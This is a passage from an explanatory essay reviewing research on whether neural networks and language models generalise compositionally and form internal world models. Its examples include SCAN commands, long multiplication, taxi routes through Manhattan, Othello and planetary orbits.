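The results were much worse when the researchers held out commands systematically. In one test, the networks trained on commands that needed up to 22 actions, then were tested on commands that needed 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% right. Its score rose to 60.2% when the researchers told it how many actions to produce, so part of the problem was that it stopped too early.

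In another test, "jump" appeared in training only by itself, while the other verbs appeared in every combination. The best network got 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. When the researchers treated "turn left" the same way, the best score was 90.3%, probably because many other commands, such as "walk left", also require a left turn. The networks had therefore produced that action in many contexts, but had only produced a jump alone. Adding 8 combined "jump" commands to the training data raised the "jump" score to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%.

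Someone who understands "twice" as a rule for any action would need no such examples. The networks seem to have learned how to use each word from examples. Even a network that did well with "turn left" could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not the simpler "jump right and turn left".

*Jump to better conclusions* replied that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalisation. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports much better results with a network that processes a command's structure separately from the meanings of its words. Convolutional networks also did better than recurrent ones, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that the convolutional networks' errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any of the rules. As with the stars and moons, the architecture affected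 which rule a network learned from the same examples.

### Long multiplication

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested this in LLMs. GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time. To see whether more training would help, the researchers trained the older GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had been trained on but failed on larger ones. The same happened when the training examples included all the intermediate steps.

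The researchers drew each calculation as a graph of intermediate results, with arrows showing which results each one depends on. This let them distinguish a local error, in which the model gets a step wrong although its inputs are right, from a propagation error, in which it does the step correctly on a wrong input. Results early in a calculation were nearly all correct. Later, correct results became rare, and propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones.

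The model did not always reach its answer through the steps it wrote. On problems with a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size absent from training, 82.3% of the correct answers followed working that contained at least one error. The model also did better on problems whose sub-calculations were common in the training data. Dziri and colleagues concluded that LLMs match stored fragments of calculations instead of following a general procedure. Their evidence fits that conclusion, but a learner who follows a procedure and becomes more reliable with practice could also do better on problems with common sub-calculations.

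### Why a known fact may be unavailable as a second step

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), Wang, Yue and colleagues looked inside a model to see how it joins two facts. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in LLMs, which passes its input up through a stack of layers. The training data contained invented facts of the form "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", and combined facts such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964". The model had to complete a combined fact like this one without first writing down "Michelle".

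The researchers left 5% of the single facts out of every combination used in training. For the other 95%, the model got at most 9.2% of new combinations right by the time it had fitted its training data. It reached almost 100% after about 50 times as much training, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. On combinations of the 5%, accuracy stayed at zero even after two million training steps.

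Wang and colleagues traced the cause by replacing internal signals with signals from a different question and checking whether the answer changed. They found that the lower layers look up the first fact and produce "Michelle", and the upper layers then look up the year. Information only moves upwards, so the upper layers need their own copy of the second fact. They gain that copy only if some training example used the fact as a second step. The model can recall the other facts when asked directly, but it stores them in the lower layers, and the signal has already passed those layers by the time the second step begins.

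The same kind of model did learn to compare unseen facts, such as two people's ages. A comparison also needs two facts, but the lower layers can look up both at the same time. Sharing parameters between layers improved composition with unseen facts too.

The experiment also supports the idea that training can favour a compact map over a list of routes. A typical training set had 40,000 single facts and about 274,000 combined ones. Storing them all separately takes about 314,000 entries, while storing two copies of each single fact takes 80,000. Wang and colleagues think the model first memorises the combinations and later moves to the more compact solution because training slightly favours solutions that need less storage. The change came sooner when the training data contained more combinations per single fact.

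A model that writes down "Michelle" before continuing avoids the problem with layers, because the name re-enters at the first layer. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) tested written steps on operations such as reversing a sequence or removing its duplicates. One operation appeared in training only by itself, while the others also appeared in chains. Models that wrote out each step stayed accurate on nine-step problems that included that operation. Models that answered directly did poorly whichever operation had been left out of the chains.

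Models are worse at joining known steps in a new order if they have never been trained on chains of steps. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small LLM for correct answers to problems about lists and similar data structures. One version, trained on single operations such as inserting a number into a list, improved at those but hardly at sequences of insertions and deletions. Another version, trained on short sequences, improved at both.

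The gap was widest in tasks that split into branches and later combine their results. Both versions performed the single operations almost perfectly, but on large tasks the accuracy of the version trained on single operations fell to nearly zero. The version trained on whole tasks did much better, though its accuracy also dropped sharply as tasks grew. It gained only modestly on tasks that also required new skills.

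### How errors accumulate

Suppose a model makes a mistake at each step with probability ε, the mistakes are independent, and the final answer is right only if all N steps are right. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the resulting probability of success:

P(success) = (1 − ε)^N

A chain of 50 steps succeeds about 60% of the time if each step is 99% accurate (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605), and about 8% of the time if each step is 95% accurate. Pessimists often conclude from this that LLMs must fail at long tasks.

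The formula's result depends heavily on its assumptions. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and Bei (2025) object that most of the text a model writes carries little risk of error, and that success depends on a few decision points. If only five of the 50 steps had a 5% chance of error and the others had none, the chain would succeed 77% of the time.

Errors are also more likely after other errors. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. If every step must be correct, only the first rate matters, because the second applies only after the chain has already failed. If the 3.1% rate held throughout, the chance of getting 50 steps in a row right would be about 21%.

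Checking has a much larger effect. Independence means that a mistake at one step doesn't affect later steps. This no longer holds when a system notices a mistake and goes back to correct it, so a wrong step no longer has to ruin the answer. Dziri and colleagues allow for recovery in one of their theorems. If a model in a wrong state returns to a right one with probability at most c per step, its long-run chance of being right is at most c/(c + ε). They assume that c is tiny, because a model that only moves forward recovers by luck. But if checking raises c to 50% and the error rate ε is 5% per step, the chance of being right settles at about 91%, however long the chain, compared with 8% for 50 steps without recovery.

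*Law And Order* (2026) tested LLMs on turning tax rules into formal calculations. Errors were concentrated in the longer chains of calculation. After repeated rounds of repair, GPT-6 reached 100% accuracy on individual lines of a separately written test set, and GPT-5.5 reached 99.8%. Checking helps less when the checker misses the same kinds of errors as the model, and retrying doesn't help with questions the model gets wrong every time, like some of the easy questions Kelly and colleagues collected in *Humanity's First Exam*.

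### When a single step gets longer

A step can contain a long computation. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) built a puzzle in which they could control the length of that computation. A hidden formula turns a row of zeros and ones into a single digit. Each term of the formula equals 1 only when four particular digits in the row are all 1, and the result is 1 when an odd number of terms equal 1.

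The model receives the terms found so far and 32 new rows with their results, and must find the next term. It has to work out what the known terms contribute to each row, cancel that contribution and see which digits account for the rest. With 255 known terms, this takes roughly 4,000 small evaluations. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

| Known terms | Sol 5.6, no tools | Sol 5.6, running code | Opus 4.8, no tools | Opus 4.8, running code |
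|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

The researchers always supplied the correct earlier terms, so mistakes could not carry over. The method for finding a term also stays the same as the list grows. The models therefore failed because there was more of the same computation to do, and they succeeded when a program did it.

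A further experiment tested whether two smaller models could carry out a method they already knew. Each model first solved a puzzle by writing and running a program. The researchers then gave it the next puzzle with the working program still in its context, but didn't let it run code. Both models scored about as badly as guessing, and three chances to revise their answers didn't help, though a person without pen and paper might do no better.

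### Solving puzzles by generating video

The way a model produces its output also affects how well it chains steps. In *ViDecide*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a video model to solve puzzles by generating a video of the solution. The puzzles included Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and FlowFree, in which paths must connect matching dots without crossing. A solution counted only if every move in the video obeyed the rules.

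Video models usually generate all frames of a clip together. The researchers compared this with generating one frame at a time, so that each move depends on the ones before it. They also tried corrective training, in which they went back to a point shortly before one of the model's failures, let it try again, and trained it on the successful attempts. Training included Sokoban puzzles with up to three boxes and FlowFree boards of up to 8 by 8 squares, but the final tests used larger puzzles.

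| Method | Sokoban, 4 boxes | Sokoban, 5 boxes | FlowFree, 9 by 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frames together | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| One frame at a time | 51% | 37% | 32% |
| One frame at a time, then corrective training | 74% | 54% | 38% |

The first two methods used the same examples and amount of training, so the order of generation explains the difference in their results. The comparison is fairest for Sokoban, where the method that generates all frames together solved 50.8% of puzzles at the sizes used in training. On FlowFree, that method solved only 1.1% of puzzles at the trained sizes, so it had little ability to carry over to larger boards.

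Applying familiar rules in a new arrangement was harder. When a simulated robot faced new layouts, the best results were 36% for stacking blocks and 18% for solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Generating all frames together gave 14% and 16%, respectively.

### A couch and a coffee table

Image generators sometimes fail to combine parts because they haven't learned the parts well enough. Diffusion models generate an image by starting with random noise and gradually removing it. In *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026) trained one on sets of pictures that showed mostly empty rooms, mostly rooms with a couch, or mostly rooms with a coffee table. Rooms with both objects made up less than 2% of each set. They then combined what the model had learned about each set to try to generate rooms with both. The samples never showed a couch and a coffee table together,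 but some showed a couch and a wall painting, which occupy different parts of a picture.

Such a failure could come from the formula that joins the parts or from the learned parts. To separate these causes, Soiffer and colleagues used simple bell-shaped distributions for which they could calculate every part exactly. With exact parts, a correction to how the parts were joined reduced the distance between the generated distribution and the right one from 0.64 to 0.08. With parts learned from 10,000 examples, the same correction increased the distance from 0.85 to 2.83.

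The learned parts were therefore the main problem. Each was accurate near its own training examples, but there were few examples of any part near the combination. Correcting how the parts were joined then amplified their errors. Soiffer and colleagues limit this conclusion to standard diffusion models and expect that designs made for combining objects could do better.

### Writing the rules in

If networks learn rules of combination unreliably, engineers can supply the rules. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, describe systems that use a network to recognise the elements of a problem and explicit rules or a solver to reason about them. A rule that "twice" means repeating an action works for "jump" as soon as the system knows that word. Marra and colleagues cite systems of this type that generalised from short sums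 to longer ones, and from the Tower of Hanoi with few disks to versions with more. They present wider generalisation as a hypothesis to test, because the rules help only if they still hold in the new setting.

The symbols must also mean the same thing in the network and the rules. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and pedestrians. It could learn to label pedestrians as red lights, and every decision would still be correct. If engineers then reused the labels in an emergency vehicle, which may pass red lights, the vehicle would drive at pedestrians. Exact reasoning can also require a very large amount of computation as the number of symbols grows. And when people write the rules, they have already broken up much of the problem for the system.

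### Choosing how to break up a problem

An LLM can also choose the decomposition itself. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) used a harness that keeps a long document outside the model. The model writes programs that search the document or pass small pieces of it to fresh copies of the model. After training on short tasks, the system applied its method to tasks 2 to 64 times as long, and its performance fell much less than that of the model without the harness. Each copy received a familiar kind of piece, even though the whole task was unfamiliar. The method also transferred between subjects when the same decomposition suited both, for example from ranking texts by writing style to ranking mathematics problems.

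Training on the short tasks transferred poorly to tasks that needed a different decomposition. On eight harder sets of tasks, it raised the average score of the stronger of two models only from 46.1 to 48.5. The researchers then had a larger model, Opus 5.5, study examples from each set and propose a way to break the tasks up. When they trained the smaller model on artificial tasks that called for the same approach, its average rose to 58.5. Nearly all of this training taught how to divide the work, so the smaller model must already have had many of the skills it needed for the pieces. Opus 5.5 could supply useful decompositions, though it had seen examples of the tasks.

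Even when a problem is broken into good steps, a model may fail to join them. The researchers took 87 tasks that the trained model solved 97.5% of the time and linked them into chains of four, with each answer unlocking the next task. If success on each task were independent, the model would complete at least 90% of these chains, but it completed 55.2%. After it was trained to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself each time, it completed 77.5%. Hinting that it should do this, without the training, made its performance worse.

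Trained models can therefore join known steps in new orders, and they do it well when they write down intermediate results and have practised similar chains. They can often extend a chain far beyond its training length if programs, checks or fresh copies of the model keep each step manageable. The evidence is weakest for problems that must be divided up in an unfamiliar way. Better joining would have helped with the chains of four tasks, but it would not have produced the couch with the coffee table, because the learned parts were at fault there. On the eight harder sets, the smaller model mostly lacked a good way to divide the work.

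## Does a model trained only on routes hold a map?

The argument is weak where it moves from premise 2 to premise 3, inferring that training doesn't produce a map because it doesn't require one. Researchers have tested this inference almost literally by training networks only on taxi directions and checking whether the networks had learned the streets.

### Rides through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used records of taxi rides in Manhattan from early 2014. They represented the borough as a graph with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They wrote each ride as a sequence of symbols: the starting intersection, the destination, a compass direction for every move (such as "N" or "SW") and an end marker. They then trained transformers from scratch to predict the next symbol. The models never received coordinates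 or the names of the intersections along the way, so they were never told where a move led.

The records gave only the start and end of each ride, so the researchers had to fill in the moves between them. For one training set, they used the shortest route. For another, they added random delays to the streets to imitate traffic, then used the route that was shortest with those delays. For a third, they generated random routes without using the records and treated the last intersection reached as the destination.

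No pair of start and destination appeared in both the training and test data. On new pairs, between 96% and 99% of the models' rides followed real streets to the right place. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. Memorising whole rides would not be enough to do this, but joining large memorised pieces of them might be.

### Why a legal next move proves little

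Earlier studies often judged such models by how often their next move was legal, and all three taxi models scored nearly 100% on this measure. Vafa and colleagues show why this is weak evidence with a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is legal if its column still has room.

A program that ignores the board and picks one of seven columns at random can still get a nearly perfect score for legal moves. If the board has 1,000 rows and every combination of column heights is equally likely, the chance that a given column has room is 1,000/1,001. The chance that all seven have room, making any choice legal, is (1,000/1,001)^7, or about 99.3%.

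A better test needs a precise account of what the model should have learned. Vafa and colleagues use a finite automaton, a fixed list of states with rules for which symbols are legal in each state and which state each symbol leads to. For the taxi, a state is the current intersection together with the destination, so there are about 21 million states (4,580 × 4,580). A model has recovered the automaton if it allows exactly the sequences that the automaton allows.

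Two Connect-4 boards can be different states even though the same next moves are legal on both. If a column has room for three more discs on one board and four on the other, no single move reveals the difference, but dropping four discs into that column does. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, generalizes this. For any two states in an automaton without redundant states, at least one sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. Even the shortest such sequence may be long, so a test that checks only the next move can miss the difference.

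The researchers built two tests on this idea. The compression test compares two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both, so a model with a consistent map should treat the two routes alike. The researchers sampled 30 continuations from the model after one route, then checked whether it gave every move in them a probability above 1% after the other route. If any move fell short, the pair failed. In the toy town, this is like checking whether the traveller recognises that the trips from A and from D pass the same corner, B.

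The distinction test takes two different states and looks at continuations that are legal from only one of them. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also treats as legal from only that state, and precision is the share of the distinctions the model makes that are correct.

| Training rides | Next move legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
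| Shortest routes | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A perfect model would score 1 on every measure. The scores depend on the 1% cut-off. With a cut-off of one in a million, the random-walk model's compression score rises to 0.99, but its distinction recall drops to 0.11 because it also accepts many illegal moves. None of the cut-offs gave any model a good score on all the measures.

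The researchers also drew the street map that the models' rides implied. They generated 6,400 rides between randomly chosen intersections. Whenever a ride used a street that doesn't exist, a program added a street, chosen so that as much of the remaining ride as possible would work. Even the random-walk model's map contained streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and streets that would have to pass above other streets. For comparison, the researchers added random errors to correct rides, at the model's own error rate, and drew a map from those. It looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the model had an incoherent map and was not just making occasional errors. This comparison assumes that a model with a good map would make errors at random, an assumption that later turned out to be wrong.

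### Detours

Tolman blocked his rats' usual path, and Vafa and colleagues similarly forced detours on the taxis. At each move, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with another legal move. Random detours used a randomly chosen legal move, while adversarial detours used the one to which the model gave the lowest probability. A route to the destination always remained. The table shows the share of rides that still reached the destination using only legal moves.

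| Chance of a detour at each move | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes, random detours | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with traffic, random detours | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks, random detours | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
| Random walks, adversarial detours | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

The shortest-route model handles detours worse than the second column suggests. Rides in its data average about 38 moves. If each move has a 1% chance of a detour, about 68% of such rides will have no detour at all, and the model completed 69%. By this rough estimate, it failed almost every time it was forced off its own route.

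The random-walk model was far more robust, and the variety of its training rides explains this better than the amount of training does. The model trained on routes with traffic was the same size and processed more symbols in training (8.4 billion, counting repeats, against 4.7 billion). A shortest route never doubles back or recovers from a wrong turn, so the data contain almost nothing about what to do after one. Robot demonstrations that show only successes have the same defect. Random walks reach each intersection from many directions, on the way to many places, and a model that predicts them well has to keep track of where it is after any sequence of moves.

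### Looking for the map inside

A model can produce a bad route because its map is wrong or because it uses a good map badly, and the route alone doesn't show which. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) therefore looked inside the random-walk model. It has 48 layers, each of which produces 1,600 numbers after each symbol.

The researchers began with a probe, a simple calculation meant to read a fact, such as the taxi's position, from the numbers inside a network. For every intersection, they averaged the model's 1,600 numbers over many moments when the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average. This gave each intersection its own pattern. On new rides, they compared the model's numbers with all the patterns and took the closest match. For 99.6% of intersections, the match was right at least 90% of the time.

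A successful probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers changed the information and checked the taxi's next move. In their teleportation test, the taxi stands at intersection X, one move from its destination. Another intersection, T, is also one move from the destination, but in a different direction. The researchers subtract the pattern for X from the model's numbers and add the pattern for T. If the model uses the position information, it should now choose the move that would be right from T, although the taxi is still at X.

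It did so in 93% of 200 trials. It never did so without the edit, and it did so in 8% of trials with the pattern of a random intersection. In a larger set of trials covering 4,202 intersections, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of the intersections.

A map must include the connections between places. The researchers looked for these by steering, which means adding a pattern to a network's numbers and seeing what changes. They inserted the pattern for one intersection, fed the model a legal move from there, and recorded which of 4,516 intersection patterns then grew most. The pattern that grew most was that of the correct next intersection for 76.6% of the streets tested, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3%. Trained probes did better and identified the correct next intersection 89.2% of the time, including for moves that the taxi didn't go on to make. Steering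 probably understates what a model has learned about streets. A smaller random-walk model did well on the probes but poorly on the steering test, which gives the model an artificially short history.

The model chooses its moves with two mechanisms. The pattern for the current intersection raises the probability of every legal move from there. A separate pattern, which the researchers call the goal compass, encodes the direction of the destination and favours moves that point towards it. When they set the compass to a direction they chose, the taxi travelled that way for the next 12 moves, with a typical error of 18 degrees. When they removed the compass, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the taxi reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away only 23% of the time, down from 94%.

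This falls well short of comparing whole routes on a map. A walker who knows which streets leave each corner and roughly where the destination lies can cross a city laid out mostly as a grid, but could do badly in one full of dead ends. Still, the model can use its map to produce routes unlike those in training. It normally wanders like the random walks it learned from, and its rides to places 10 to 25 moves away were on average 3.7 times as long as necessary. Beckmann and colleagues found a pattern that controls this wandering. When they turned it down, the rides that arrived were only 1.26 times as long as the shortest route, and 89% still arrived, compared with 95% before. Random walks rarely produce such direct routes over these distances, so the model is very unlikely to have stored them.

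### Losing the place

The patterns for the 4,516 intersections overlap, and most of their variation fits into 244 dimensions. Networks often store more patterns than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. This saves space, but the patterns interfere with one another. On average, strengthening one intersection's pattern by one unit also strengthens its closest neighbour's by about 0.67. The correct intersection normally has by far the strongest signal. If that signal is weak and there is a lot of noise, another intersection's signal can be stronger, and the model then favours moves that are legal at that other intersection.

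Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar patterns, so when the model confuses two of them, its next move is often legal anyway. It can then recover because it uses the last several positions to update its estimate of where it is. When the researchers erased past positions from its memory, it identified the current intersection only 15% of the time, compared with 92% when they restored the last six. Marcus's example of a world model, the ant that keeps track of where it is as it wanders, works in a similar way.

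Beckmann and colleagues then returned to the stress test, their name for the kind of ride behind the strange street maps. The destinations in these rides were typically 32 moves away, compared with 9 in the training data. The model reached 81% of them and made an illegal move on 8.5% of rides. Most of the illegal moves, 57%, came when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Such moments make up 5.4% of the stress test and 0.1% of the training data.

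In this situation, the signal for the true position becomes much weaker. Noise also grows with the length of the ride. The median strength of the correct signal was 360 on the researchers' scale in harmless mix-ups, 244 when a similar intersection took over and caused an illegal move, and 171 when the one that took over had almost nothing in common with the correct intersection. In about a quarter of the illegal moves, the correct intersection was still the strongest, but enough others were active to change the move chosen. The researchers reproduced the same failures by weakening the signal and adding noise during rides that were going well.

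Adversarial detours put the model in the same situation by different means. With a 75% chance of a forced move at each turn, the model made an illegal move on 25.6% of 10,000 rides. No single forced move disrupted the model's tracking of its position more than one of its own moves would have. But each forced move is the model's least likely legal move, which nearly always leads away from the destination, so a series of them leaves the taxi far from its goal late in the ride, on a very unusual route.

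If a weak position signal causes the failures, then strengthening it should prevent some of them. The researchers added the pattern for the true intersection after every move:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stress rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Rides completed despite adversarial detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.52 | 0.69 |

The edit is good evidence about the cause, but it isn't a practical fix. It prevents about two thirds of the bad stress rides and only a quarter of the failed detour rides, and it depends on someone outside the model who knows where the taxi is.

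The compression test measures something other than its designers intended. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, the model correctly placed both routes at the same intersection, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. Its errors came later, during the long continuations. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and only moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. A high score can also be misleading, because the model can give both routes the same wrong continuations. Early in the training of a smaller model, the score was 0.40 even though 98% of its stress rides contained an illegal move.

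Premise 3 is therefore false of the random-walk model. Although it was trained only on rides, it formed a representation of places and connections from which it could work out new routes. It still fails out of distribution, as the argument predicts, but for a different reason. It loses track of its position on long rides when the destination is still far away, even though its map contains the streets it needs.

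The taxi tries to drive through a building in either case, but the remedy differs. More examples of ordinary short rides would be a poor remedy, while examples of long and difficult ones might help, as Beckmann and colleagues suggest. Longer training may help too. Two smaller models that processed six times as many symbols completed about 78% of rides with adversarial detours. Their maps were no better overall than the large model's, but they lost their place less often.

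### The models that learned shortest routes

The good news about the random-walk model doesn't carry over to the other two. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to all three.

| | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified reliably | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where teleportation usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
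| Next intersection along a street identified | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections with all legal moves identified | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Typical error in following the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Rides completed despite adversarial detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The first row may be too pessimistic. A more flexible probe identified the taxi's position from the shortest-route model 92% of the time, compared with 54% for matching against average patterns. Vafa's team had already reached 91% with their own probe. But inserting the patterns from the better probe changed the taxi's next move less often than inserting the average patterns did. The position can mostly be read from the model, but it is less clear how much the model relies on it.

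These two models closely resemble the driver in the popular comparison. They produce excellent routes between new pairs of places and have a fair sense of the destination's direction, but they fail once pushed off course. The model that produces the best routes has one of the worst maps. The two larger models had the same architecture and number of parameters, so the choice of rides explains why only one of them had a map.

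The training objective may also matter. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), the network must predict its own next internal state as well as the next symbol. A network trained this way on random walks had the most accurate record of streets of any model Beckmann's team measured, at 94.8%. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) changed the objective for a model trained on shortest routes, and reports that the model performed better when 1% of moves were detours. That is the mildest level of the original test, so the result doesn't yet show that a better objective can replace varied rides.

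Even with random walks, the map takes a long time to form. Beckmann and colleagues trained a smaller model of their own and measured it during training. After 1,500 of 300,000 training steps, the complete set of legal moves was readable for 87% of intersections, but only 9% of the intersections could be told apart reliably. The model had learned what kind of intersection it was at before it learned which one. It distinguished 71% of intersections by step 10,000 and 99.6% by the end. Over the same period, the share of stress rides without an illegal move rose from 3% to 95%, so a model stopped early in training would have fitted the critics' description.

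### Othello

The best-known case of a network with an internal map is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and a disc flips any of the opponent's that it traps in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced the model. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) notes that it received neither the rules nor any information about the board, and that it learned to predict legal moves, not good ones. Probes could still read the state of the board from the model's internal numbers, and changing those numbers changed the moves it predicted. Marcus accepts this example as solid. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the test with seven language models and concluded that all of them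 had learned the layout of the board.

As with the taxis, the result depends on the training data. Vafa and colleagues compared two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on games of randomly chosen legal moves scored 0.98 on compression and 1.00 on distinction recall, while the version trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27. When they replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, the model trained on random games still completed 97% of games legally, and the model trained on championship games completed only 5%. Champions avoid bad moves, so their games cover a small part of what can happen on a board.

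*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, found weaknesses that tests of legal moves had missed. It gave trained Othello models the further task of outputting the whole board. The predicted boards often contained errors, but their legal moves frequently matched those on the correct boards. The models had apparently kept only as much of the board as they needed to predict the next move, and grouped together boards that allow the same moves.

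Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping among the taxi model's intersections. They interpret it more favourably, because in their model the individual intersections remain distinguishable within each group, and the grouping makes confusions less harmful. Both interpretations can be right, because a network that groups states by their legal moves may or may not also keep those states distinguishable. Finding out requires a further test.

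### Planets

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that had learned to predict orbits had also made progress toward learning Newton's law of gravitation. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described how planets move along ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. His law also answers questions unrelated to predicting orbits.

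Researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions for new ones were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all of them nonsense. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. When the program was run on the answers of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

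The network could therefore predict orbits without having a single law of force, but it may have had some other compact description. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the problem to the format of the data. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own unrelated symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were close together, and it only partly succeeded. Gravitational force depends on distance, so a model without accurate distances is unlikely to find the law.

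Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training to keep small errors from growing. They then varied how many past positions the network received. With the last 100, it represented the orbit roughly as Kepler did, as an ellipse. The ellipse's size and shape could be read almost perfectly from the network's internal numbers (R² of 0.998), and the force less accurately (about 0.9). With only the last two positions, the representation was closer to Newton's, which is based on force. The force could then be read with an R² of 0.999, and the ellipse with about 0.9.

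The second result is less surprising than it sounds. Under Newton's law, the next position after a short time step is roughly twice the current one, minus the previous one, plus a term proportional to the force. A network given only two positions can hardly predict well without computing that term. The researchers also used probes on simplified orbits and did not repeat the test of learning a new task. Still, the original network's failure doesn't show that networks can learn only unrelated tricks. The Kepler-like network had a coherent model of orbits, which was wrong only for learning about forces, and it made better long-range predictions than the Newton-like one.

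### What should count as a world model?

Some of the disagreement over these experiments is about definitions. Vafa and colleagues set the strictest standard in the taxi study, where a model recovers the world only if it allows every legal sequence and no illegal one. A single illegal move in a million rides would fail this standard, so they also measured degrees of success. The orbit study instead tests whether a model learns new tasks as though it represented the right states. Liu and colleagues require a model to learn the mechanism that generates the data, and regard accurate prediction as necessary but not sufficient. Beckmann and colleagues prefer to drop the question of whether a model has a world model, and to study separately how it represents places, tracks its position and chooses a direction.

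Marcus argues that an internal model deserves the name only if the system can use it. A 2023 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that the locations of cities could be read from the internal numbers of LLMs. Marcus replied that models which "can't be used downstream are scarcely worthy of the name". His colleague Ernest Davis proposed a test. The extracted map put a number of North American cities in the Atlantic, so an LLM that really uses this map should give the wrong distance from one of those cities to a city in the right place. Davis bet that LLMs would not make this error.

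In the teleportation test, the researchers gave the taxi model a false position, and the model acted on it. This is roughly the test Davis wanted someone to run on LLMs. The goal compass passes the same kind of test, but other information in the model hasn't. A probe can read latitude and longitude from the intersection patterns with an R² of 0.988, but Beckmann and colleagues do not show that the model uses them. Information shouldn't be counted as part of the map just because a probe can find it.

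Marcus also wants models that support reliable inferences on new questions, and the taxi model does less well by that standard. But a model can hold a map without using it reliably, just as people who know a city well can still get lost.

An early test of LLMs found the opposite problem, in which a model could list connections correctly but couldn't reliably use them to plan. *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) tested eight LLMs on small sets of connected rooms. Each model read a description of the rooms and was asked for the best way to a reward, sometimes after a door was blocked or a shortcut opened. The whole map was in the question, so the models didn't have to learn it from routes. GPT-4, the strongest, scored 0.99 out of 1 when the goal was one step away, but 0.55 when it was three steps away and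 0.55 on one kind of detour. It could list which rooms were connected, yet more than 20% of its four-step plans used a connection that didn't exist.

Those models are long out of date, and the study had no human comparison, so its scores are weak evidence about current systems. Its finding that a model can state the connections but fail to plan with them is still useful. GPT-4 had the connections in its prompt but was weak at putting them in order. The random-walk taxi model had a different problem, because it held the connections in its parameters but was weak at tracking its position.

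## Can search find routes that no example contained?

The taxi models had to keep track of their own position, and GPT-4 had to put the connections in its prompt in order by itself. A program that plays chess or Go by search has neither problem. It stores the position exactly, uses the rules to work out where each move leads, and compares many sequences of moves before choosing one. But there are far too many sequences to compare them all. With 30 possible moves in every position, there are about 590 trillion ways to play the next ten moves.

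### How AlphaZero chooses a move

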